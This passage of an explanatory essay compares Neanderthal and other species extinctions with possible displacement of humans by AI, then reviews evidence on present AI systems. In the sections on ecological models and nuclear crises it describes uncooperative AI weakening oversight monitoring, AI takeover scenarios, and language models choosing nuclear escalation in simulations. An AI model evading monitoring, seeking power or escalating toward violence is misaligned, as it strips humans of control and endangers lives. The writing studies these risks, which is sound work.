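If a12 is 0.9, ten newcomers use as much of population 1's resources as nine more members of population 1 would. If a12 is 0, the newcomers take nothing that population 1 needs. The equation for population 2 is the same with the 1s and 2s swapped.

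Suppose the land could support 100 of population 1 or 150 of population 2. If both overlaps are 0.9, 150 of population 2 use up enough to support 0.9 × 150 = 135 of population 1. That is more than the 100 the land can support, so population 1 dies out. If both overlaps are 0.5, even 150 of population 2 would use up only enough to support 75 of population 1. Population 1 falls from 100 to about 33 and stays there.

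| Overlap (a12 and a21) | Population 1 in the end | Population 2 in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 133 |
| 0.6 | 16 | 141 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 150 |

In general, population 2 drives population 1 to extinction if a12 × K2 is more than K1 and a21 × K1 is less than K2. In this example, that happens once the overlap passes two-thirds. If a12 × K2 is less than K1 and a21 × K1 is less than K2, both populations survive. If a12 × K2 is more than K1 and a21 × K1 is more than K2, either population can eliminate the other, and which one survives depends on their starting numbers.

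The competitive exclusion principle covers the extreme case, in which two populations live on the same limiting resource. They cannot coexist indefinitely, so even a slight advantage decides which one survives. A slight advantage matters less if the overlap is incomplete. If the land could support 140 members of population 1 instead of 100, about 26 would survive even with an overlap of 0.9.

In this model, Population 1 can die out without any attack, just because slightly too few of its children survive to replace their parents. Suppose it would grow by 0.8% a year with plenty of food. In the example with an overlap of 0.9, it would shrink by about 0.28% a year once the newcomers had filled the land. At that rate, 10,000 people would dwindle to ten in about 2,500 years, and people alive at the time might not notice the decline.

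The model is compatible with violence. If newcomers with spears drove Neanderthal families off the best hunting grounds, that could appear in the equation as a larger a12.

### The case for competition

Neanderthals and modern humans probably wanted some of the same food. *Neanderthals versus Modern Humans* (2011) used isotopes, forms of chemical elements that can reveal what an animal ate, and reported evidence of competition for resources. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* (2023) linked the two groups' coexistence to how many plant-eating animals the land could support, as one would expect if both depended on the same herds.

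*A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction* (1997) assumed that Neanderthals and modern humans shared an ecological niche, meaning that they lived in the same way on the same resources, and concluded that Neanderthal extinction "seems unavoidable". That assumption largely determines the conclusion, because coexistence is hardest when niches overlap completely.

Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, tried to separate the effects of competition from those of climate. They collected dated archaeological sites from three periods between about 43,300 and 36,500 years ago, the first mostly mild, the second very cold and the third mild again. They then used a computer program to work out where Neanderthals and modern humans could each live, by comparing the sites with terrain and simulated temperatures and rainfall.

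They then took the conditions Neanderthals had lived in during the cold period and looked for them in the milder period that followed. The area with those conditions grew, whereas it should have shrunk if climate was destroying the Neanderthals. But Neanderthal sites from the milder period were confined to Mediterranean regions, while modern humans had expanded across most of central and southern Europe. Banks and colleagues concluded that competition, rather than climate, was the main cause of the extinction.

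The study's argument against climate as the cause is stronger than its argument for competition. Ruling out climate supports competition only if there is no third explanation, and the study did not test whether Neanderthal populations were too small to last.

The evidence from the last period was also thin, with only five Neanderthal sites. Banks and colleagues wrote that the conditions at earlier sites predicted the later sites better than chance. But by their own figures, a match that good would happen by chance 6% to 14% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance.

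The dates are another problem. Banks and colleagues acknowledged that radiocarbon dating often makes samples of this age look younger than they are. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) puts the disappearance between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago, but the last period in the 2008 study began 38,600 years ago. If the 2025 paper is right, Neanderthals had already disappeared by then, and the five sites are older than Banks and colleagues thought.

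More recent studies also count against climate as the only cause. In *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (2025), Degioanni, Cabut and colleagues used 123 Neanderthal fossil sites to estimate how much land suited Neanderthals before modern humans settled in Europe. Highly suitable land grew from 2.2% of the study area at the start of the period to 3.5% between 64,000 and 51,000 years ago. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (2025), a simulation of Spain and Portugal, found that severe cold spells greatly reduced Neanderthal numbers but caused extinction only if the population was already fragile.

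Degioanni and colleagues could not explain why Neanderthals declined or moved south despite having plenty of suitable land. If Neanderthal numbers were already falling before modern humans arrived, competition between the two can't have started the decline, though it could still have driven the remaining Neanderthals to extinction.

### Dying out without a better rival

Neanderthals may have died out simply because there were too few of them. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* (Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that between 5,000 and 70,000 were alive at once, in small, isolated groups. The researchers simulated such populations with software that conservationists use for endangered animals. They left out competition and based birth and death rates on those of modern hunter-gatherers, so nothing in the simulation made Neanderthals inferior to modern humans.

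The simulations covered the dangers of inbreeding, Allee effects and bad luck. Inbreeding makes children more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene. Allee effects are the problems animals have when they are scarce, such as difficulty finding a mate or enough helpers for a hunt. An example of bad luck is a run of years in which nearly all the babies are boys.

Vaesen and colleagues ran each simulation ten times, with each run covering 10,000 simulated years. Inbreeding alone threatened only populations that started with about 50 people. They thought it was unlikely to have killed off the Neanderthals, even if the Neanderthals lived in a hundred separate bands of that size. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* (2019) gives inbreeding more weight, citing abnormalities in the bones of one Neanderthal family as support for the idea that it played a role in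 the extinction.

Allee effects were more dangerous. In the simulations, women had a child every three years on average if they had no trouble finding a partner. The formula for the share of women giving birth each year is:

share giving birth = one-third × N / (N + A)

N is the number of people, and A is the strength of the Allee effect. In a population of 1,000, an A of about 300 lowers the share of women who give birth each year from one-third to one-quarter, which means each woman has a child every four years on average. All ten simulated populations died out at that rate. Four years is well within the range of 2.3 to 5.4 years for modern hunter-gatherers, so a fairly small drop in births could have driven the Neanderthals extinct.

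This shows that small numbers might have been enough to end the Neanderthals, but it doesn't explain why they died out when they did. The study cites genetic evidence that Neanderthal numbers had been low for most of the previous 400,000 years. If they had faced a 10% risk of extinction every 10,000 years, their chance of lasting that long would have been only about 1.5%. Something probably changed near the end, and the arrival of modern humans is an obvious candidate. Vaesen and colleagues suggested that the newcomers might have done harm just by settling between Neanderthal groups, which made it harder for the groups to find each other.

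Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, showed that newcomers could also have replaced the Neanderthals without being better at anything. In their main simulation, Europe has room for a fixed number of bands. At each step, a randomly chosen band dies out and is replaced, usually by a copy of another randomly chosen band but occasionally by a band from Africa. Neanderthal bands are as likely to die out as modern human bands, and as likely to be copied.

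If every modern human in Europe dies, more can come from Africa, but nobody can replace the last Neanderthals, so the Neanderthals always lose in the end. In a Europe with 100 bands, a single band of newcomers has about a 1% chance of eventually taking over the continent. If 500 such bands arrive, each with its own 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99%.

Kolodny and Feldman checked whether this could have happened in the time available, which they took to be 12,000 years. In one of their examples, with 5,000 people living in bands of 50, their explanation fails only if each territory changed hands less than about once every 500 years. That makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that modern humans had no advantage. They presented it as the simplest explanation, one that anyone arguing for an advantage would have to show is inadequate.

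### Interbreeding

The Neanderthals may also have partly merged into the larger population of modern humans. Some Neanderthals had children with modern humans, and people outside sub-Saharan Africa still get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. Amadei and colleagues built a mathematical model in which small groups of modern humans keep joining Neanderthal communities and having children there. Although neither group has an advantage in the model, nearly all the Neanderthal genes disappear within 10,000 to 30,000 years.

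A simplified calculation shows how a small, steady flow of immigrants could have ended the Neanderthals. If immigrants made up 1% of the parents in each generation, then after 400 generations, or about 10,000 years, the Neanderthal share of the community's genes would be 0.99 to the power of 400, or less than 2%. Neanderthals would have vanished as a distinct people without anyone having to starve or be killed.

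Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe*, found evidence that mixing was rarer than this. They compared simulations with DNA from 102 hunter-gatherers and 613 early farmers from ancient Europe. The hunter-gatherers got 2.4% of their DNA from Neanderthals on average, and the share rose from the south-east to the north-west. The simulations that best fitted this pattern had modern humans spreading from the south-east and rarely having children with Neanderthals.

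We can't tell how common mixing was from the overall percentage alone. If 10,000 Neanderthals had merged completely into a population of 490,000 modern humans, their descendants would also have had 2% Neanderthal DNA. The geographical pattern is more informative, but how we interpret it depends on the simulation.

Tsoupas and colleagues also wrote extinction through competition into their program, so its results are not evidence that competition ended the Neanderthals. An older simulation study, *Modern Humans Did Not Admix with Neanderthals during Their Range Expansion* (2004), gives another reason for caution. It concluded that the two groups had rarely, if ever, interbred, but the sequencing of the Neanderthal genome later showed that they had interbred.

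### What specialists think

Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (*An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, 2021) asked specialists how much each of these factors contributed. They emailed 622 researchers who had recently published articles mentioning Neanderthals and also recruited people on Twitter. The 216 respondents rated each factor from 0 to 6.

Demographic factors, such as small populations and inbreeding, averaged 3.41. Environmental factors averaged 3.08. Competition with modern humans came last, at 2.40. The ratings for individual factors give a more detailed picture:

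| Factor | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Small population | 4.44 |
| Climate | 3.20 |
| Modern humans' social advantages | 3.19 |
| Inbreeding | 3.12 |
| Epidemics | 2.76 |
| Modern humans' technological advantages | 2.60 |
| Modern humans' cognitive advantages | 2.19 |
| Modern humans' physical advantages | 1.51 |

Cognitive advantages got one of the lowest ratings in these results, which makes it hard to cite the Neanderthals as a clear case of a cleverer species outcompeting a less clever one.

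However, the average for competition probably understates how important respondents thought it was. The average combines ratings for five kinds of advantage, and few people would expect all of them to have mattered. Someone who thought that social advantages were decisive and the other four irrelevant would give ratings of 6, 0, 0, 0 and 0, for an average of 1.2. Respondents rated social advantages alone nearly the same as climate.

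Specialists also disagreed a lot about competition and the environment, and almost a third answered "don't know" about epidemics. The researchers checked whether these disagreements reflected the specialists' social and political attitudes and found no evidence that they did.

The categories also overlap. A population might be small because rivals have taken its food, and a small population would be less able to survive a harsh winter. Someone who rates small population size as an important cause may still think the Neanderthals would have survived if modern humans had stayed in Africa.

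### Evidence of violence

There is very little evidence that modern humans killed Neanderthals. Degioanni and colleagues wrote that nobody has substantiated direct confrontations between them. The best-known possible case is a Neanderthal man from Shanidar Cave in Iraq, who had a partly healed cut on one rib. Some researchers think the cut came from a light thrown spear, a weapon they associate with modern humans. But one wound can't show who threw the spear, and the injury might have been an accident.

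The lack of evidence of violence doesn't mean that the two groups lived in peace, because archaeologists have found the remains of only a few hundred Neanderthals from several hundred thousand years, and many ways of killing leave no mark on the bones. The survey did not list violence as a separate factor. The Neanderthals are therefore a poor example for people who expect AI to kill with weapons, but they don't show that displacement is usually peaceful.

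### "Sometimes" and "by default"

People who debate AI risk have argued about what the Neanderthals' extinction shows. One exchange took place on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2024, in the comments on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), an essay about when an AI would have reason to try to take over the world. Matthew Barnett, who later wrote the essay on AGI and subsistence wages, argued that AI systems would usually do better by trading with people than by fighting them, because war is wasteful and the attacker might lose. He also expected any such war to have AI systems and people on both sides.

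Erich Grunewald replied that the same considerations had applied to modern humans and Neanderthals. Violence took resources and was risky for modern humans, Neanderthals had every reason to fight back, and no single person controlled all the modern humans, who probably often fought each other. The Neanderthals still went extinct, and he thought this was largely because of what modern humans did. He added that AI systems might likewise compete with people for land and energy, and that their numbers might grow faster. He acknowledged that the analogy was imperfect and inconclusive.

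In response, Barnett separated two claims:

- When two populations live alongside each other, the less intelligent one sometimes dies out because of competition and violence.
- When two populations live alongside each other, the more intelligent one by default develops goals that lead to the other's extinction, unless the two share the same values.

He accepted the first claim and said he had been arguing against the second. He also thought the evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent was rather weak.

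Barnett was right to separate the claim that something happens sometimes from the claim that it happens by default. A single extinction can show at most the first. Showing the second would require looking at many encounters between populations, including those in which both survived. The Neanderthal evidence doesn't establish even the first claim, because specialists don't agree that competition was the main cause of the extinction or that Neanderthals were less intelligent.

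But Grunewald did not need the second claim to answer Barnett's original argument. He only had to show that the cost of war doesn't guarantee the weaker side's survival. Kolodny and Feldman's model supports this point, because its newcomers replace the Neanderthals without fighting a war or being better at anything.

### Where the analogy fits AI

Kolodny and Feldman's model of how the Neanderthals died out has a parallel in AI. If people shut down a dangerous AI system, somebody can build another, just as more modern humans could come from Africa, but nobody will replace humans if they die out. Even if each AI system has only a small chance of displacing humanity, the overall risk grows as long as people keep building such systems. Unlike the Neanderthals, though, people can decide whether more of these systems get built.

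In the competition model, AI systems could also drive people extinct without eating any food. By the figures used earlier, a robot needs about 25 square metres of solar panels, and a person needs about 2,000 square metres of cropland. If the panels are on cropland, each robot takes up an eightieth of the land that feeds one person, so the overlap, a12, is only 0.0125. But extinction depends on the overlap multiplied by the number of robots. The world's cropland feeds about 8 billion people, so the panels for 640 billion robots would cover all of it.

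If the robots' panels stayed in the desert, the overlap in land use would be zero, and adding more panels there would not take any food from people. The model treats the overlap as fixed, but it would rise if the AI's industry expanded from the deserts onto farmland.

Modern humans could live in Europe without Neanderthals, but AI still depends on people to run. In the equations, this dependence would make a21 negative, because losing people would reduce the amount of AI the world could support. The Neanderthals' extinction is therefore no evidence about what happens when the newcomer depends on the people it might displace.

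Another difference is that Neanderthals could survive in part through descendants by interbreeding with modern humans, but people can't have children with software. Barnett suggested that humanity's best long-run hope might be to merge with AI. That would require technology that doesn't exist, and it isn't clear that the result would count as human survival.

Speed also matters, because extinction could involve billions of early deaths or hardly any. At the 0.28% annual decline in the earlier example, humanity would take about 5,000 years to fall from 8.3 billion to 5,000 people. An industry that doubled every year or two could take the farmland within decades, and people would then starve. The Neanderthals, by contrast, might have died out through slightly lower birth rates, with few unusual deaths in any one year.

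The largest difference is population size, with more than 100,000 times as many people alive today as in even the highest estimate for Neanderthals. Inbreeding, trouble finding a mate and a run of bad luck could wipe out a few thousand people in scattered bands, but not a population of billions. If these caused the Neanderthals' extinction, the analogy is a poor guide to how displacement by AI would begin.

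The Neanderthals' extinction might be a better guide to what would happen to the survivors of a catastrophe. Suppose a pandemic left 5,000 people in a hundred isolated groups of 50. They would be in much the same position as the last Neanderthals, and each group might be too small to last on its own. Unlike the Neanderthals, they would know there could be other survivors on distant continents, and they might have boats and radios to look for them. If an AI's machines occupied the land between the groups, they could keep the survivors apart without attacking anyone, much as Vaesen and colleagues suggested modern humans did to the Neanderthals.

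## How people have driven other species extinct

The Neanderthals are only one case, and too few of their bones survive to settle what happened to them. Biologists know much more about the hundreds of species that have died out since 1500. People killed some of them and took the habitat of others, so these extinctions include rough counterparts to both routes and to all three causes of extinction that Richards and colleagues listed in *Noema*.

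Killing animals that people see as a threat is a closer match for the attack route than hunting for meat, fur or ivory, because an AI would gain almost nothing from human bodies. Sheep farmers in Tasmania blamed the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, for their losses, and the island's government paid bounties on more than 2,000 thylacines between 1888 and 1909. The last known thylacine died in a zoo in 1936. Disease and habitat loss may also have contributed to the extinction.

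### What threatens living species

In 2016 Maxwell and colleagues published a count of threats to wildlife in *Nature*. It covered 8,688 species from the Red List, the international register of extinction risk, according to *Guns, Nets and Bulldozers* (2016), a press release from the Wildlife Conservation Society. Overexploitation, which means taking plants or animals from the wild faster than they can replace themselves, threatened 72% of these species, and farming threatened 62%. These figures add up to 134%, so at least 34% of the species faced both threats.

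This makes killing look slightly more common than habitat loss. But overexploitation includes logging, which kills trees and removes the habitat of everything that lives in them. A count of threats also can't show which one does the most harm to a species that faces several.

*The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss* (Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues, 2022) screened more than 45,000 studies and used 163, all of which compared at least two causes of biodiversity loss. Changes in how people use land and sea, mainly the spread of crops and livestock, did the most damage overall. Direct exploitation, which includes fishing, logging, hunting and the wildlife trade, came second, though the difference could be due to chance. Land-use change was clearly the leading cause on land, while exploitation ranked first at sea.

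The overall ranking is a poor guide to what threatens any particular species, because nearly 30% of the individual comparisons contradicted it. Jaureguiberry and colleagues also measured biodiversity loss broadly, including falling populations and changes in which species live together, so a species that loses 90% of its members counts heavily even if it never dies out.

### What finished off the species that are gone

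*Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025) describes a University of Arizona study by Kristen Saban and John Wiens of 912 plant and animal species that died out over the last 500 years. Most lived only on islands, where the usual cause was invasive species that people had brought, such as rats, pigs and goats. On continents the main cause was habitat loss. Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025) adds that nearly a quarter of the island extinctions happened in Hawaii, and that three-quarters of the continental ones happened in rivers and lakes.

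*Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* gives similar evidence from the Red List, which names invasive species as one cause of extinction for 261 of 782 extinct animals (33%) and 39 of 153 extinct plants (25%). In both groups, they are listed more often than hunting, harvesting and farming.

Rats fit neither route neatly. Sailors did not release them to kill birds, so the extinctions were a side effect, as in displacement. But the birds didn't starve. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* identifies predation, including attacks on eggs and chicks, as the main way that invasive species have wiped out birds. The nearest AI equivalent would be a machine or organism that an AI built for another purpose and failed to contain, and that then killed people.

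Invasive predators eat native species, while invasive competitors take their food or space. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* reports that the predators are far more likely to cause extinctions. This is evidence against the idea that a stronger competitor soon eliminates a weaker one. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because competition can take thousands of years to eliminate a population and most of these invasions are only a few centuries old.

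Saban and Wiens warned against using past extinctions to predict future ones. Most species that have died out lived on islands and faced invasive species, while most threatened species today live on continents and are losing their habitat. Mongabay reports that extinctions from habitat loss have become more common over time and those from overharvesting rarer. Arguing from the last 500 years that displacement is the smaller danger therefore means relying on a pattern that is already changing.

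Killing and habitat loss also reinforce each other. *Circling the drain* describes rainforest in Veracruz, Mexico, where clearing trees leaves large animals with too little space and lets poachers reach parts of the forest they couldn't before. In Hawaii, pigs damage the forest in ways that help invasive mosquitoes spread, and the mosquitoes carry malaria to the birds. Attributing each extinction to a single cause is often a simplification.

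### A sea cow, a butterfly and a pigeon

Steller's sea cow was a slow, kelp-eating relative of the manatee that grew to about eight metres. When Europeans first described it in 1741, probably no more than a few thousand were left, around two islands in the Bering Sea. Fur traders stopped there to kill sea cows for meat, and the animals were gone by 1768, 27 years after that first description.

The Xerces blue was a butterfly that lived on the coastal sand dunes of San Francisco. As the city grew, people built over the dunes and the plants that the butterfly's caterpillars ate, and nobody has seen one since the early 1940s. People killed the sea cow for its valuable body, but they had no use for the butterfly and no hostility toward it, and it died out because they wanted the land where it lived.

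Both species had small ranges, unlike humans. The passenger pigeon is a more worrying comparison, because there were probably 3 to 5 billion of them in North America when Europeans arrived. Hunters used the telegraph to learn where the flocks were nesting and the railways to ship the dead birds to cities, while farmers cleared the forests where the pigeons fed. The last one died in Cincinnati Zoo in 1914.

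The passenger pigeon population fell from billions to zero within decades. Hunters did not have to track down every bird, because the pigeons bred in enormous colonies and seem to have done badly without them. People can raise children in small groups, so an attacker would have to pursue human survivors much further than hunters did the last pigeons.

### The large animals of the Ice Age

Before any of this, most of the world's large land animals had disappeared. Mammoths, giant ground sloths and marsupials the size of a rhinoceros died out over tens of thousands of years as people spread across the world. Researchers have argued for decades about whether hunters or the changing climate killed them.

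The evidence that people drove large animals extinct is mostly about timing. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that American animals survived many similar climate changes without major losses before people arrived. *Scientists’ warning*, a review of threats to island wildlife, likewise dates the start of extinctions on the continents to the arrival of people in Australia and the Americas. Islands that people reached later kept their large animals for longer. Mammoths survived on Wrangel Island, north of Siberia, until about 4,000 years ago, several thousand years after they died out on the mainland.

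Researchers who blame the climate point out that many American species disappeared as the last Ice Age ended, when temperatures changed quickly and grassland turned into forest or bog. They also note that archaeologists have found very few sites where people killed these animals, and none for many of the extinct species.

Hunters could have driven large animals extinct without leaving many kill sites, because large animals breed slowly. Suppose a species has 100,000 members and can grow by 2% a year. If hunters kill 3% a year, the population shrinks by 1% a year and falls below 100 in about 690 years. Hunters would kill about 3,000 animals in the first year, spread across a continent, and few of the bones would last. A drier climate that cut the growth rate from 2% to 1% would do the same harm as hunters killing another 1% a year, so hunting and climate may both have contributed.

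Even if people were responsible, it would still be unclear whether they killed the animals, burned the vegetation, or hunted the prey that other predators needed. The forum post suggests that losses were heaviest among large mammals that competed with people, directly or indirectly. But mammoths, which people ate, did not compete with them much.

Africa lost far fewer large animals than other continents. The post attributes this to the animals' long evolution alongside people, and suggests that humans might adapt to AI in the same way. African elephants and their ancestors had more than a million years to adapt to hunters whose weapons improved very slowly. People would have much less time if AI systems kept improving every year. Dogs, the post's other hopeful example, did well because people found them useful and bred them to be more useful.

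### Counting the species that survived

A list of extinct species doesn't show how often species survive. To estimate the probability of extinction from the record, forecasters use a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the one in question. The share of those cases that ended in extinction is the base rate, and it varies widely with the choice of class.

| Reference class | Share that died out |
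|---|---|
| All known plants and animals, last 500 years | 0.05% |
| Species whose extinction risk experts have assessed, same period | 0.6% |
| Great apes other than humans, so far | 0% |
| Large animal species after people arrived | 50% |
| Land birds of Hawaii | 70% |
| Native reptiles of Rodrigues, an island in the Indian Ocean | 100% |

The first two rows compare the 912 extinctions in Saban and Wiens with the nearly 2 million species in their data and with the 163,000 that have a Red List assessment. Both figures are probably too low, because many species must have died out before anyone recorded them. The last two rows come from CREAF (2026), an ecological research centre in Catalonia.

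Humans resemble several of these classes. They are large and breed slowly, like the Ice Age animals, but they also live on every continent and eat almost anything, like rats, which have thrived. The seven other species of great ape, humans' closest living relatives, all survive, but all are endangered, and their future depends on what people do with their forests.

A commenter on the forum post preferred a narrower class, the other upright-walking relatives of humans, and argued that our ancestors had out-competed all of them and driven them extinct, which would make the base rate 100%. However, *Ardipithecus*, one of the commenter's examples, died out millions of years before *Homo sapiens* existed. The base rate will always be 100% if every extinct species is assumed to have been driven extinct by its successors.

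Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* is the most thorough attempt to choose among such classes. He began with the damage people have done, then asked whether people were typical. Other apes and monkeys are also clever compared with most animals, but as far as he knew, none had driven another species extinct. He therefore divided the human figures by the number of great apes, and again by the number of primates.

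| Loss | Humans only | Average for a great ape | Average for a primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large animal species after people arrived | 50% | 6.3% | 0.11% |
| Large animal genera (groups of related species) after people arrived | 67% | 17% | 0.93% |
| Mammal species projected to die out within 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.035% |

The same extinctions can thus support a base rate of 50% or of about 0.1%. Dividing by eight treats gorillas and humans as equally good models for a superintelligent AI. That makes sense for someone who doubts that a new AI would have much power over the world. But gorillas have caused no extinctions because they lack the power to, so the human figure seems the better match for an AI that had already taken over.

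Freitas-Groff also considered how fast an AI would cause extinctions. If it were as slow as people were, it would cause practically none in its first 50 years. If the amount of computing set the pace, it could do in 50 years everything that people did over tens of thousands of years. He gave weight to both assumptions, and his average for this whole class was a 6.7% chance of extinction within 50 years.

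His other classes gave lower figures. Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and biological attacks, averaged about 0.005% over 50 years. Frightening inventions averaged about 4%, even though none has caused human extinction, because he used a statistical rule that never returns zero. After *n* inventions and no extinctions, it puts the risk from the next one at:

0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1)

If people have survived 81 frightening inventions, the risk is 0.6%. Sorting those inventions into 12 broad categories, and using the number of categories as *n*, raises the risk to 3.8%, although the history is the same.

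Freitas-Groff estimated an overall chance of AI-caused extinction by 2070 of between 0.01% and 17%, with averages from 0.03% to 4%. He estimated that AI would control between 5% and 60% of the resources people have now, with averages from 16% to 26%. He called the work rough and the figures only a starting point. They still support the observation that people have taken land and resources from far more species than they have wiped out. On this evidence, loss of control looks considerably more likely than extinction.

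He also noted that the competitive exclusion principle appears to have little empirical support, and that his species figures are some evidence against it. None of his base rates separates deaths by killing from deaths by habitat loss, so we can't use them to tell which route is more dangerous.

### Ecological models of AI

*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) proposed assessing the risks of AI with indicators from theoretical ecology, and derived three from models of populations and ecosystems. Such indicators avoid the problem of choosing a reference class, because researchers would measure them in AI systems themselves. But an indicator that works for fish or forests is useful for AI only if AI systems grow and interact as the model assumes.

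*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a human population and an AI population that affect each other. AI systems range from entirely self-directed to more helpful to people, and the more successful types spread. In normal times, the entirely self-directed type multiplies fastest if people have nothing to offer. But a larger human population can do more to help AI systems through a shock, which favours the more helpful types, and those in turn help the human population to grow. The AI population grows without limit in every case, but the human population is guaranteed to do so only if the prevailing type of AI at some point becomes helpful enough.

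This is a mathematical version of the argument about people and bees, and it has the same weakness. If machines could repair and rebuild one another after every shock, the helpful types would lose their advantage.

EleutherAI, a research group, built a model in which both competing populations are AI. It divides the AI labour used to build new AI systems into cooperative work, which makes future systems easier to oversee, and uncooperative work, which makes them harder to oversee. Each kind of work tends to lead to more of the same kind. Cooperative work also produces some uncooperative systems by accident (EleutherAI calls this leakage), and developers find and fix some of them.

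A simplified version shows why the uncooperative share can settle at a steady level. Suppose that in each generation 2% of cooperative labour turns uncooperative by accident, and developers fix 6% of uncooperative labour. When 25% of all labour is uncooperative, 2% of the other 75% is 1.5% of the total, and 6% of the 25% is also 1.5%, so the share stays at 25%.

EleutherAI's central estimate is also about 25%, well above the 10% that it treats as high risk. Halving the leakage would bring its estimate to just under 10%, but would only bring the share down to 14% in the simplified version. One likely reason is that cooperative AI does some of the monitoring in the full model, so each improvement makes the next one easier. The same feedback can work in reverse. The uncooperative share passes 20% about five months after AI labour first contributes as much as human labour in the fastest failures,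 and after about 1.4 years on the median failing path.

EleutherAI admits that the model assumes all misbehaviour can spread itself from one generation to the next, which isn't true of AI today. If only a fraction can, the uncooperative share stays small. The model stops at the loss of control and doesn't include deaths, weapons or land.

Like Geist and colleagues, EleutherAI wants indicators that would give early warning. Its best candidate is the rate of misbehaviour that developers observe, which usually rises with the true rate. But uncooperative systems also weaken monitoring, so the observed rate rises more slowly, and every safe path in the model has a dangerous counterpart that looks almost the same.

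## What present AI systems do and consume

Researchers can test today's AI systems directly and read records of what they did, so this evidence is firmer than comparisons with Neanderthals or sea cows. By late 2026, AI had contributed to a number of deaths. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, had broken into computer systems without permission. Data centres, which run AI and much of the internet, were using about as much electricity as Germany.

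### Deaths so far

For *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched three public AI incident databases in April 2025 for cases where somebody died or could have died. Robots were the largest group, with more than 50 incidents. Well over 30 of these were fatal crashes involving self-driving or partly self-driving cars, mostly Teslas. In many cases it is unclear whether the car's Autopilot software was on. Road crashes of all kinds kill about 1.2 million people a year.

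About 15 incidents involved weapons or other military uses. In almost all of them, a person decided to attack. The possible exceptions involved Kargu-2 drones in Libya and KUB-BLA drones that Russian forces used in Ukraine.

Incident counts are a poor guide to the number of deaths, because one entry can cover a single car crash or part of a war. One entry concerns a report that Israel used AI to identify 37,000 Hamas targets. Tuovinen found it hard to tell how much of the controversy over such systems was about AI rather than the high number of civilian deaths in Gaza.

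Other people died without physical contact with a machine, some after following navigation apps into danger. In two cases, people suspected that conversations with a chatbot had contributed to a suicide. Tuovinen also found incidents involving a biometric identity check for welfare payments, an algorithm that set staffing levels in a care home, and a system that ranked patients waiting for liver transplants. These are the survey's closest cases to displacement, because software helped decide who got resources they needed to live. But the software didn't take those resources for itself, and Tuovinen warned that AI's role in some of these cases was unclear.

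The survey contains no case of an AI killing people to gain power or resources. One researcher sorted mostly public reports to produce it, so it would miss any death that nobody had connected with AI.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

An AI trying to release an engineered virus would need somebody to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language models help people with almost no laboratory experience. The study recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, without a teacher, to attempt five tasks similar to those involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence.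 They tried to produce a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

The main test was whether people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Too few people succeeded in either group for this result to show that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the lower rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

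The other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly lowered people's chances of success or more than doubled them.

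The models often gave people the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners may not know enough to notice such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial is better evidence about misuse than about misalignment. A misaligned AI could hire or trick an experienced virologist, and the trial did not measure how much AI helps experts. But participants got their laboratory and supplies for free, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. The models were from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warned against using the results to estimate the worst that newer models could do.

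### Language models in nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both models announced an intended action and then chose an actual one, which could be different. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They included threats, conventional attacks and tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on a battlefield, unlike strategic nuclear weapons, which are meant for an enemy's homeland.

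The table shows how often each model reached each level in its games.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war in two games, both times because the simulation replaced its choice with a more extreme one. Payne had programmed these occasional replacements to represent accidents. Gemini chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn of a game about the fear of a first strike.

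The models used none of the eight listed ways to give ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. Threats also usually failed to de-escalate the conflict, since opponents backed off after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

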